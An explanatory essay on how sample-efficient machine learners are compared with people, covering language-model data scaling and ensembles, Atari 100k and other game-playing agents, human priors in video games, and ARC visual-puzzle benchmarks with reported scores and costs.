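The theory also predicts that, with the best choice of models and training time, the loss falls towards a floor that depends on the amount of text. In one of the solved cases, halving the remaining distance to that floor takes sixteen times as much computing. These results are for a far simpler kind of network than a language model, with noise-free data and exactly as many parameters as examples, so the rates may not carry over. It seems safer to believe that a floor exists, since no amount of computing can recover a fact that the text doesn't contain or imply.

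Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every input. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters write new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of the new text and the original text. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83 per cent of the benefit. Even a student that learned from text written by just one model of its own size did much better than that model.

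A student can do better than its teacher, even though neither has any information from outside the text, because ordinary training doesn't get everything out of the text and a teacher presents the same material in a more useful form. From the sentence "she poured the tea", a model learns only that the writer chose "tea", while a teacher's predictions also show that "coffee" would have been nearly as good and "gravel" would not.

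Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained 3-billion-parameter version of Llama further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With standard settings, it averaged 30.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. Smaller batches and repeated passes through the text raised this to 35.8 per cent, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6 per cent. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 per cent, so by their count the ensemble needed 17.5 times less data. But the 73-billion-token run used the standard settings, which were clearly poor at 4 billion tokens, so part of the 17.5-fold difference is probably due to bad settings. The comparison also leaves out all the text from Llama's pretraining.

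### The 12.9-fold saving

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a saving of 12.9 times from 100 million tokens. Their method, also called q0, reduces the computation needed to train an ensemble. During one long training run, it repeatedly increases the size of the adjustments to move the model away from its current solution, then reduces them so that the model settles into a new one. It saves a copy at the end of each cycle, usually after two passes over the text. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it. q0 then uses a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble. The largest experiment made 960 passes and saved 480 copies.

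The 12.9 is relative to nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. Mandal and colleagues worked out how much text a nanochat model would need for the same loss. Reading their other results off the same reference curve shows where the saving comes from:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Text that nanochat needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 3.802 | 2.3 times as much |
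| Four ordinary passes | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0, 256 passes, copies not learning from each other | 3.028 | 10.8 times |
| q0, 256 passes | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0, 960 passes | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

A plain ensemble with strong weight decay accounts for most of the saving. The new techniques raise the saving from 10 to 12.9 but lower the loss by only 0.06 nats. At this point, extra text helps nanochat so little that it would take hundreds of millions more tokens to produce even a small drop in loss.

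On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the largest q0 ensemble averaged 66.0 per cent and the plain ensemble 64.4, with a standard error of about one point on each set. On one of the sets, which consists of fairly easy school science questions, mostly with four options, the q0 ensemble got 49 per cent right. An adult who had encountered 100 million words ought to do far better. So even the models that learned the most from a human-sized amount of text in these experiments remain well behind people in what they can do with it.

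The saving in text also requires much more computing. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model for 100 million tokens would have 5 million parameters and be trained on the text once. The q0 models have 1.8 billion parameters and make 960 passes, which takes roughly 350,000 times as much computing. If pretraining compute grew fourfold a year, it would take about nine years to increase by that much.

### What a different network design adds

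Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A recursive transformer uses the same layers several times. This gives the model more steps of computation on each word without adding parameters it could use to memorise the text, so one might expect it to suit scarce data.

Gülbahar and colleagues tested recursive models with as little as 10 million words. Their model averaged 46.2 on tests of grammar, word prediction in longer passages and the properties of things, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. Performance peaked at sixteen rounds through the shared layer and fell slightly with more. With 100 million words, a recursive model of 404 million parameters beat an ordinary one of 1.2 billion, but it used much more computing. These gains are small, and recursion has done more on puzzles,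 where small networks of this kind learn from very few examples.

Design might matter more if it changed the exponents of the scaling law, because models would then be on the different curve that Patel thinks people are on. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions to the usual view that a better design helps by the same factor at every scale. The best design starts with a shallow model and adds layers partway through training, on the idea that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth only later. At the largest scale tested, it needed 1.8 times less computing than a standard transformer, and the researchers project 2.7 times less at ten thousand times that scale. In runs of this kind, the amount of text grows roughly with the square root of computing, so a 2.7-fold saving in computing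 means about 1.6 times less text. The exponent does change, but by far too little to account for the difference between models and people.

Chen and colleagues also made ten passes over 100 million tokens and found that repeating layers reduced overfitting. The model with repeated layers matched the best ordinary model with 2.2 times less computing. The q0 models and the plain ensembles they are compared with also repeat some of their layers, so the design accounts for some of the 12.9, though we can't say exactly how much. But one ordinary pass was worth only 2.3 times nanochat's text, even with the design, the optimiser and the other settings combined. Most of the rest came from repeated passes, regularisation and pooling. On present evidence, the training recipe matters several times more than the architecture.

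### Practising on patterns before reading

Researchers have also tried to give models a useful prior before training them on any text. In pre-pretraining, a model first trains on artificial patterns that a computer can generate without limit. One kind is nested brackets, in which every bracket that opens must later close, as clauses do in a sentence. Another uses neural cellular automata, grids of cells that change from step to step under a hidden rule, so the model must infer the rule to predict the next grid. The approach resembles Frank's idea of helpful wiring at birth.

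The inventors of the cellular-automaton method reported that it improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.7 per cent in a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a smaller model and found a similar gain of 5.4 per cent. They then changed only the scale of the random numbers that a model's word representations start from, which improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 per cent. The advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared, because it had been making up for a poor starting point.

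When Stern and colleagues tuned the starting values for every method and allowed extra computing for pre-pretraining, both brackets and cellular automata still helped models that were then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A short, useful prior should have roughly this effect, since it matters most when experience is scarce. The small budgets are also about the size of a child's, so the result slightly supports Frank's idea.

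Pre-pretraining never beat ordinary training on loss when both used the same amount of compute. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating that text worked better than training on brackets. Forgetting may be part of the reason, since the models got steadily worse at the bracket patterns once training moved to ordinary text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language.

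### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of about five times throughout that range. The curves they fitted for ordinary training and for ensembles have nearly the same exponents, which implies that the saving would stay constant with more text. But their largest experiment used about 12,000 times less text than a training run of 20 trillion tokens, and the q0 experiment used 200,000 times less than such a run.

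The other evidence is mixed. The ceiling on repeated text that Qin and colleagues measured falls with scale, and the benefit of artificial patterns was gone by a billion tokens. But the benefit of Chen and colleagues' depth-growing design grew with scale, and a model they trained with eight times the computing of the runs they had fitted performed as they predicted. They retuned the settings for each design and think earlier studies missed such gains by not doing so. The results of Qin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because Qin and colleagues measured what repetition adds to one pass, while Kim and colleagues measured what weight decay and ensembles add to a model that already repeats its text. Nobody has tested the full recipe on trillions of tokens, so we don't know whether the savings last at that scale. If the full 12.9-fold saving did carry over, it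 would reduce the lower of Patel's ratios between models and people from about 75,000 to about 6,000.

The founders of Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory started in late 2025, want to train models with less data and less computing at once, whereas ensembles and repeated passes save text by using far more computing. The laboratory has no product yet, but it raised $1 billion from investors in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

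## Video games: two hours of practice

Video games allow a closer comparison between people and machines than language does, because both can play the same game for the same length of time and be scored in the same way. The score also serves as an answer key, so games show how fast a machine learns when its performance is easy to grade.

### Two hours of Atari

The usual test is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games for the Atari 2600 console. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, starts each game with an untrained network and may take 100,000 actions, which is about two hours of play. Because each game scores differently, researchers convert the results to a common scale:

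normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (person's score − random score)

Random button-pressing scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the human scores to a professional player. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the player had the same practice limit as the agent. So both had about two hours at each game, but the professional had also played many other games.

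The strongest results come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The agent, which has the same name, begins by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. One part compresses the screen into a short list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action, then predicts the next list and any points scored. Training compares these predictions with what happened in the game. The agent therefore learns from every frame, even when it scores no points, much as a language model learns from every word of a text.

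The agent then searches inside the world model before each move. It samples several actions, plays them forward in the model, drops the less promising ones and looks further ahead with the rest. The action it chooses is usually better than its network's initial choice, so training moves the network's output towards the search results.

EfficientZero V2 also learns from stored play. A recording from the first half-hour shows what the agent scored from a position when it still played poorly, which may be far less than it could score now. The agent therefore searches again from such positions with its current networks and learns from the new estimates. Early in training, when its world model is still unreliable, it relies more on the points it actually scored.

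### Where the agent wins and loses

Wang and colleagues report a mean normalised score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286, though their published scores for each game give 2.68 and 1.23. The agent beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The mean overstates its typical performance because Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for nearly half the total normalised score.

| Game | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
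|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 0.62 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that an agent pressing buttons at random will almost certainly never get across in the time allowed. It then has no success to learn from, like the model in the first section that never passes a task. Other agents that explore differently do score, and one of them, DIAMOND, averages 33, above the human reference.

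Practice alone doesn't seem to solve Private Eye, a detective game with long stretches between rewards. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gave agents 25 times as much play, about fifty hours. DreamerV3, another agent that learns a world model, averaged 3,046 points, less than a twentieth of the human score. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that Atari 100k consists of games that do not need advanced exploration or memory, so the choice of games also favours machines.

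Newer agents do not appear to have overtaken EfficientZero V2. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an agent that beats the human score in 14 games, with a mean of 1.799 and a median of 1.045. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of an agent called BBF into an ensemble. This raised the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, from 0.84 to 0.96 but used eight times as much computing. Making a single network about five times larger lowered it to 0.72. EfficientZero V2's published scores give about 1.26 on a similar measure, though Feigenbaum and colleagues limited their agents' training to save computing.

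### Taking away what people know

Two hours is a long time for a person to practise a simple game. Many people can work one out in a minute or two, because they recognise most of what is on the screen. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this recognition helps by redrawing a game to hide what its parts were (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018).

They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but did not tell them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. The versions in the table differed in appearance or controls but had the same layout and shortest route.

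| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
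| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. Players seem to have benefited most from assuming that anything that stands out from its background is worth investigating. Babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months, long before they know what a ladder or a key is for.

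With every visual cue hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore leave out some of the slowest players.

A harder-looking screen might slow down any learner, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a machine on a smaller game. Their agent earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference, but the agent took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. This fits the design of its network, which was built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

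The agent still needed far more actions than people. In an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the pictures gave no clues. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Removing those clues cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, their advantage would still be about 120-fold. By this rough estimate, the visual cues explain about one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the agent.

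The rest could come from a better learning rule or from knowledge that the researchers left in place. Even the players with no visual cues knew that games have goals, that things fall and that a wall does not vanish when they look away. The agent also dates from 2018, and newer ones might need much less practice.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, people saw a princess, went straight to her and ended the game without finding rewards hidden nearby. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

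### Building the same knowledge into a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse. Their program, EMPA, is built on the assumptions that a game consists of objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that some objects have goals such as chasing the player. It has to learn which objects do what and how to win.

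EMPA keeps a set of possible rulebooks and judges each by how well it explains the game so far. This is Bayes' rule:

P(rulebook | play so far) ∝ P(play so far | rulebook) × P(rulebook)

EMPA starts by giving equal weight to every rulebook it can describe. A game with ten kinds of object has at least 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks, but picking one out takes only about 125 bits of information. EMPA also chooses informative moves. It plans to touch kinds of object it has not yet seen in contact, then uses its best rulebook to plan a way to win.

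The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games that showed every object as a plain coloured block. They scored each learner on how many levels it finished and how few actions it took. EMPA was between ten times less and ten times more efficient than people on 79 games. A standard deep-learning agent, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to finish the first two and never finished the rest.

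EMPA had important help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to interpret images. The games were also written in the same formal language as its rulebooks, so the right rulebook was nearly always among the ones it considered. Tsividis and colleagues accept that the method might work less well in a world that doesn't fit its assumptions so neatly. Even with this help, EMPA failed at many games when they replaced its planned exploration with random moves.

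The two experiments make it doubtful that people need an exotic learning rule to learn games quickly. People learn much more slowly when familiar cues are hidden, and EMPA, which uses an old rule of probability, learns at about human speed once it has the right assumptions. The experiments do not show that deep learning would do equally well with the same assumptions, since EMPA is not a neural network. One reader of Knoche's post dismissed EMPA as irrelevant to a gap in deep learning, while another replied that it still shows how much of people's speed comes from their priors.

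### Neural networks that already know about games

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people on twelve games like EMPA's. At each step, a model received a text description of coloured objects and their positions. It could learn only from the record of play in its prompt.

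Most of the models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but DDQN and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more. People eventually solved 75 per cent of the levels, while the best model solved 65 per cent and the weakest 11 per cent. Some smaller models repeated a winning route exactly, including detours they had already identified as unnecessary.

Neural networks can therefore learn a new game in about as many moves as a person if they start with enough relevant knowledge. These networks had been trained on vast amounts of text, which may have included descriptions of similar games, and their instructions contained general hints about games on a grid. The problem of sample efficiency then shifts to pretraining, where they acquired that knowledge.

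The text descriptions also meant that the models did not have to interpret images. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on images from 20 Atari games. The game paused while a model chose its action, so slow responses did not count against it. The models often misjudged which way things were moving, and some kept repeating old actions after the screen had changed. Agents trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which the researchers had such an agent. Newer models may do better, but poor perception often limited these ones, and that is a different problem from poor sample efficiency.

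### AlphaStar's thousands of years

The most famous figures on machine practice come from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army while hiding their plans from an opponent. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind (2019) found that an early version trained only by imitation beat the game's "Elite" computer opponent 95 per cent of the time. That opponent plays at about the level of a human in the gold league, far below the professionals. AlphaStar then trained against a growing pool of other agents. It eventually ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

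Knoche puts its experience at roughly 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of play against other agents. Bouchard puts the play against other agents at 60,000 years. He deliberately overestimates a professional's practice at sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in all. By that estimate, people still learn more than 2,500 times faster. With Knoche's figure, the ratio is about 580.

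Real players practise much less than that, so the true ratio is probably larger. But AlphaStar's total, like the size of a training set, is only an upper limit on how much practice a machine needs. Results on Atari games show how much trying to reduce practice can help. Tsividis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents without a world model needed tens or hundreds of hours to become competent at games that people pick up in minutes. EfficientZero V2 now beats the professional's score in over half of its games after two hours of play.

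Bouchard also uses AlphaStar to make a point that does not depend on the exact ratio. Some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the few hundred players at the top of each region met it repeatedly and learned its habits. Bouchard expects a professional to lose a short match against such an agent but win a series of a hundred games over a month. This is a guess based on anecdotes, but people did keep learning between games, while the AlphaStar agents they faced had stopped learning.

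### Learning from recordings alone

A world model can also learn without interacting with the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game of digging and building. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground to find diamonds.

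Dreamer 4 had 2,541 hours of recorded human play and no live practice. It first learned a world model, which predicts the video given the players' actions. It then learned to predict which actions players took when pursuing each of 20 tasks, and when the game recorded a success. Finally, it practised inside the world model. Each imagined run started from a recorded moment, and the agent graded the run using its own predictions of success.

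In 1,000 hour-long tests, it made a stone pickaxe over 90 per cent of the time and an iron one 29 per cent of the time, but found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent, or about one test in 140. An earlier agent, OpenAI's VPT, learned by imitating 270,000 hours of video and rarely got beyond making sticks. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps, where imitation was least reliable. Still, 2,541 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and an experienced player almost never needs 140 attempts to find a diamond.

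The result on labels may matter more outside games. When the world model was trained on all the video but given the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, its predictions scored 85 to 100 per cent of the full model's result, depending on the measure. Most of what it needed to learn was in the unlabelled video. This is one reason robot developers want world models, since a half-trained robot can break things while it practises.

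One limit on performance is now how quickly the world model learns. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested an agent on 25 games it had not seen. The agent scored 0.181 with a frozen world model and 0.455 with one that kept learning during play. With a perfect world model, the same exploration method scored 1.392.

### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2 needs less real play because it does more computation for each moment of play. If it searched 32 imagined positions before each move, as it does on simulated robot tasks, it would add 3.2 million imagined moves to its 100,000 real ones. That is about 64 hours of play at normal speed, and relearning from old recordings adds more. If imagined moves count as experience, it learned from several days of play rather than two hours.

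Byrnes thinks imagined games should count when comparing machines with people. He imagines someone showing that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest. "I still care about the 40,000,000 number," he writes. He adds that a person who replays a chess game in their head has stopped paying attention to the world. Imagined practice therefore takes the place of new experience for people, but a machine can add millions of imagined games without missing any new experience.

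Knoche sees imagined practice as a way to use more computing in place of data. He thinks the brain probably does something similar, and that language models would need less real data if they could plan and practise inside a good world model. On this view, part of the gap in sample efficiency comes from developers' choices, because running a real program to check an answer has usually taken fewer resources than imagining the result.

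How much people practise in their heads is uncertain. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that some learning from replayed experience may happen in dreams or quiet moments. That could help someone who practises for weeks, but Dubey's players finished in under two minutes, with no time to sleep. When a reader asked whether the brain might run fast simulations unconsciously, Byrnes said he did not find that plausible. If he is right, imagined practice is a poor explanation of how people learn new games so quickly.

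Knoche's way of counting is more useful for a developer who has plenty of computers and few real answers, because practising on a graded example a thousand times doesn't use up any more examples. But imagined practice can only get more out of the answers that real experience has supplied. If EfficientZero V2 never crossed the road during its two hours of real play in Freeway, it could play imagined games for years and still not learn that crossing scores a point.

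## Visual puzzles taught by two or three examples

A learner can spend hours improving at a game such as Breakout. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that allows almost no practice. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few solved examples.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his formula, greatly simplified, each task adds

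skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Experience is what the system takes in while learning the task. AlphaStar would get little credit for its thousands of years of practice, and a program whose authors had built in the answers would get little credit either.

### One puzzle

*PotARCin*, a 2026 study by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, includes a puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row has one grey square and two black ones, and the position of the grey square sets the colour of the whole row in the answer: red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. In the first solved example, the grey squares run from the top right corner to the bottom left, so the answer's rows are green, yellow and red from top to bottom. That example would also fit a rule that colours each row by its height in the grid. The second example rules this out,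 because all three grey squares are on the right and all three rows turn green. In the new grid, the grey squares are at the right, left and middle, so the rows of the answer are green, red and yellow.

Once a solver suspects that position sets colour, the first example is enough to determine all three colours. The hard part is thinking of that rule, because many others fit the examples. One program for generating extra versions of this puzzle uses wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row by the region that contains the odd square. That rule fits every example too, but a person would have little reason to guess it. A few examples are enough only because people share a sense of which rules are likely. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge that ARC requires to basics such as objects, counting and simple geometry, much like the knowledge that helped Dubey's players.

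### How a model with fixed parameters can learn

A language model receives the solved grids and the new one as a single sequence of tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with earlier ones and brings in information from those that match best. Training has fixed how the model makes these comparisons, but the information depends on the prompt. Suppose a prompt pairs one made-up word with 7 and another with 2, then repeats the first word. A circuit that finds the word's earlier occurrence and copies what followed it will produce 7. The model has then used a pairing that was not in its training data, without changing any parameters.

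Reasoning models can also use the solved grids as a very small answer key by writing down a possible rule, applying it to the grids and trying another if the results are wrong.

This is fast learning, since the model needs only a few examples and holds what it learns in its working context. But the circuits behind it come from slow learning. Web pages are full of lists, tables and repeated names, so a model that can pick up a pattern partway down a page predicts the rest better. Pretraining strengthens that ability over billions of tokens, so the model has, in effect, practised learning from a few examples an enormous number of times before it sees an ARC puzzle.

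### Scores and costs

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original version of ARC, and ARC-AGI-2 keeps its format but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the solved examples with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but is not told the rules or the goal. The scoring compares how many moves the player takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures sample efficiency directly, at least within each game.

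People average 60.2 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and the best human score is 98 per cent, according to figures collected in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025). The best human score on ARC-AGI-2 is 100 per cent. The AI results for December 2026 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and a yearly contest.

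| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training puzzles | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84–89% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% | Under $8 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry | 91.25% | At most about 42 cents a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
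| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept between moves | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept between moves | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from Beger and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per puzzle instead of the usual two but used the easier training puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports the Poetiq result and describes it as well beyond human level. The 42 cents is the most an entry could spend per puzzle, based on the contest limit of $50 for 120 puzzles in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. A year earlier, the winning entry scored only 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

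Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The best verified score rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July, before GPT-6 Astra's results in September. With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used $19,000 of computing to play games that people can finish unaided. More thinking reduced the bill. At medium effort in the standard set-up, the model scored 38.6 per cent and cost $48,000 because it made more moves.

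### What large models practise on

A large reasoning model may need each solved grid only once during the test, but the amount of data it trained on beforehand is much larger and mostly unknown. That data includes trillions of tokens of general text and, for some models, ARC itself. Beger and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and they think other leading models probably had similar exposure.

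A language model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC's choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary. But *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the right colours in their reasoning without being told them, so they must have learned the convention elsewhere.

Software around the model can get more out of the few examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system built on an open language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids, test them and pass them to another copy for revision. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, on the public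 leaderboards. The model's parameters did not change in response to the test games, although one selected entry for each test used a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

### What small networks practise on

Researchers can count nearly all the data used to train smaller networks, because developers train these networks from scratch on ARC puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Its simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), scored 44.6 per cent with only 7 million. Like the recursive language models that Gülbahar and colleagues tested, TRM uses the same few layers repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, and improves the draft with each pass.

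Developers train these networks on the solved examples instead of supplying them as a prompt, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. They expand each puzzle into 1,000 versions by rotating it, reflecting it and swapping its colours. For example, reflecting the grey-square puzzle from left to right gives a puzzle in which a grey square on the left means green. The rule has changed, but the puzzle still makes sense, so developers gain a new puzzle without having to write one.

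Hu and colleagues treated ARC as a problem of turning one image into another. They first trained their 18-million-parameter network, VARC, on the 400 ARC training puzzles, plus about 1,000 extra examples of each produced by a program. For each new puzzle, they used test-time training, adjusting the network's parameters on that puzzle's own solved examples. They gave the puzzle a fresh set of numbers to represent its rule, made 50 altered versions of it and trained on them for about 70 seconds. The network then answered from 510 views of the new grid, each placed and scaled differently, and the two most common answers became its two guesses.

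In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) worked out how many examples these methods use. A presentation means showing the network one example once.

| | TRM | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples for general training | 1,302 | About 400,000 |
| Versions of each | 1,001 | 1 |
| Presentations in general training | 130 million | 40 million |
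| Solved examples in a typical new puzzle | 3 | 3 |
| Versions of each | 1,001 | 51 |
| Presentations for that puzzle | 300,300 | 15,300 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 44.6% | 54.5% |

TRM's original setup mixed the examples from new puzzles into the general training data, so 300,300 is the number of presentations it would receive per puzzle if it trained on each new puzzle separately. At one second per presentation, a person would need 83 hours to get through that many, and more than four hours to get through VARC's 15,300.

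The altered versions add no outside information about a puzzle, so sample efficiency looks very different under the two counts. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also trained fresh copies of VARC for each puzzle, starting from random parameters and using only that puzzle's solved examples, with no other puzzles, photographs or text. With 1,001 versions and about 300,000 presentations per puzzle, VARC solved 35.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. If only outside examples count, that is remarkably efficient learning, though it took about half an hour of computing per puzzle.

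Much of VARC's score depended on built-in visual assumptions, such as the idea that a shape keeps its identity when it moves or changes size. When Hu and colleagues removed these assumptions, the score fell from 54.5 to 26.8 per cent. A version with 66 million parameters did slightly worse than the one with 18 million.

Practice on other puzzles matters too. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck kept VARC's presentations at 40 million in general training and 15,300 per new puzzle, but replaced the 400,000 generated examples with altered versions of the original 1,302. VARC scored 34.9 per cent, almost 20 points lower than with the generated examples. This was a single run, but the difference is large. The generated examples also depend on human work, because somebody had to understand each rule before writing a program to produce more examples of it.

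An ensemble of VARC and a second vision network reached 60.4 per cent, matching the average person. But on ARC-AGI-2 the ensemble scored 11.1 per cent, VARC alone 8.3 and TRM 7.8. Faisal reports that a later network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, a large improvement but still far below the best language-model systems.

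In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The whole run cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of sample efficiency if one excludes methods that rely on large language models, large amounts of synthetic data or assumptions supplied by people.

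### Learning a rule or recognising it

Chen's system could not have memorised the answers to the hidden puzzles, because nobody had published those answers. Its training could still have included similar rules. Vakde says that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A solver trained on all of those concepts only has to recognise a new combination of them.

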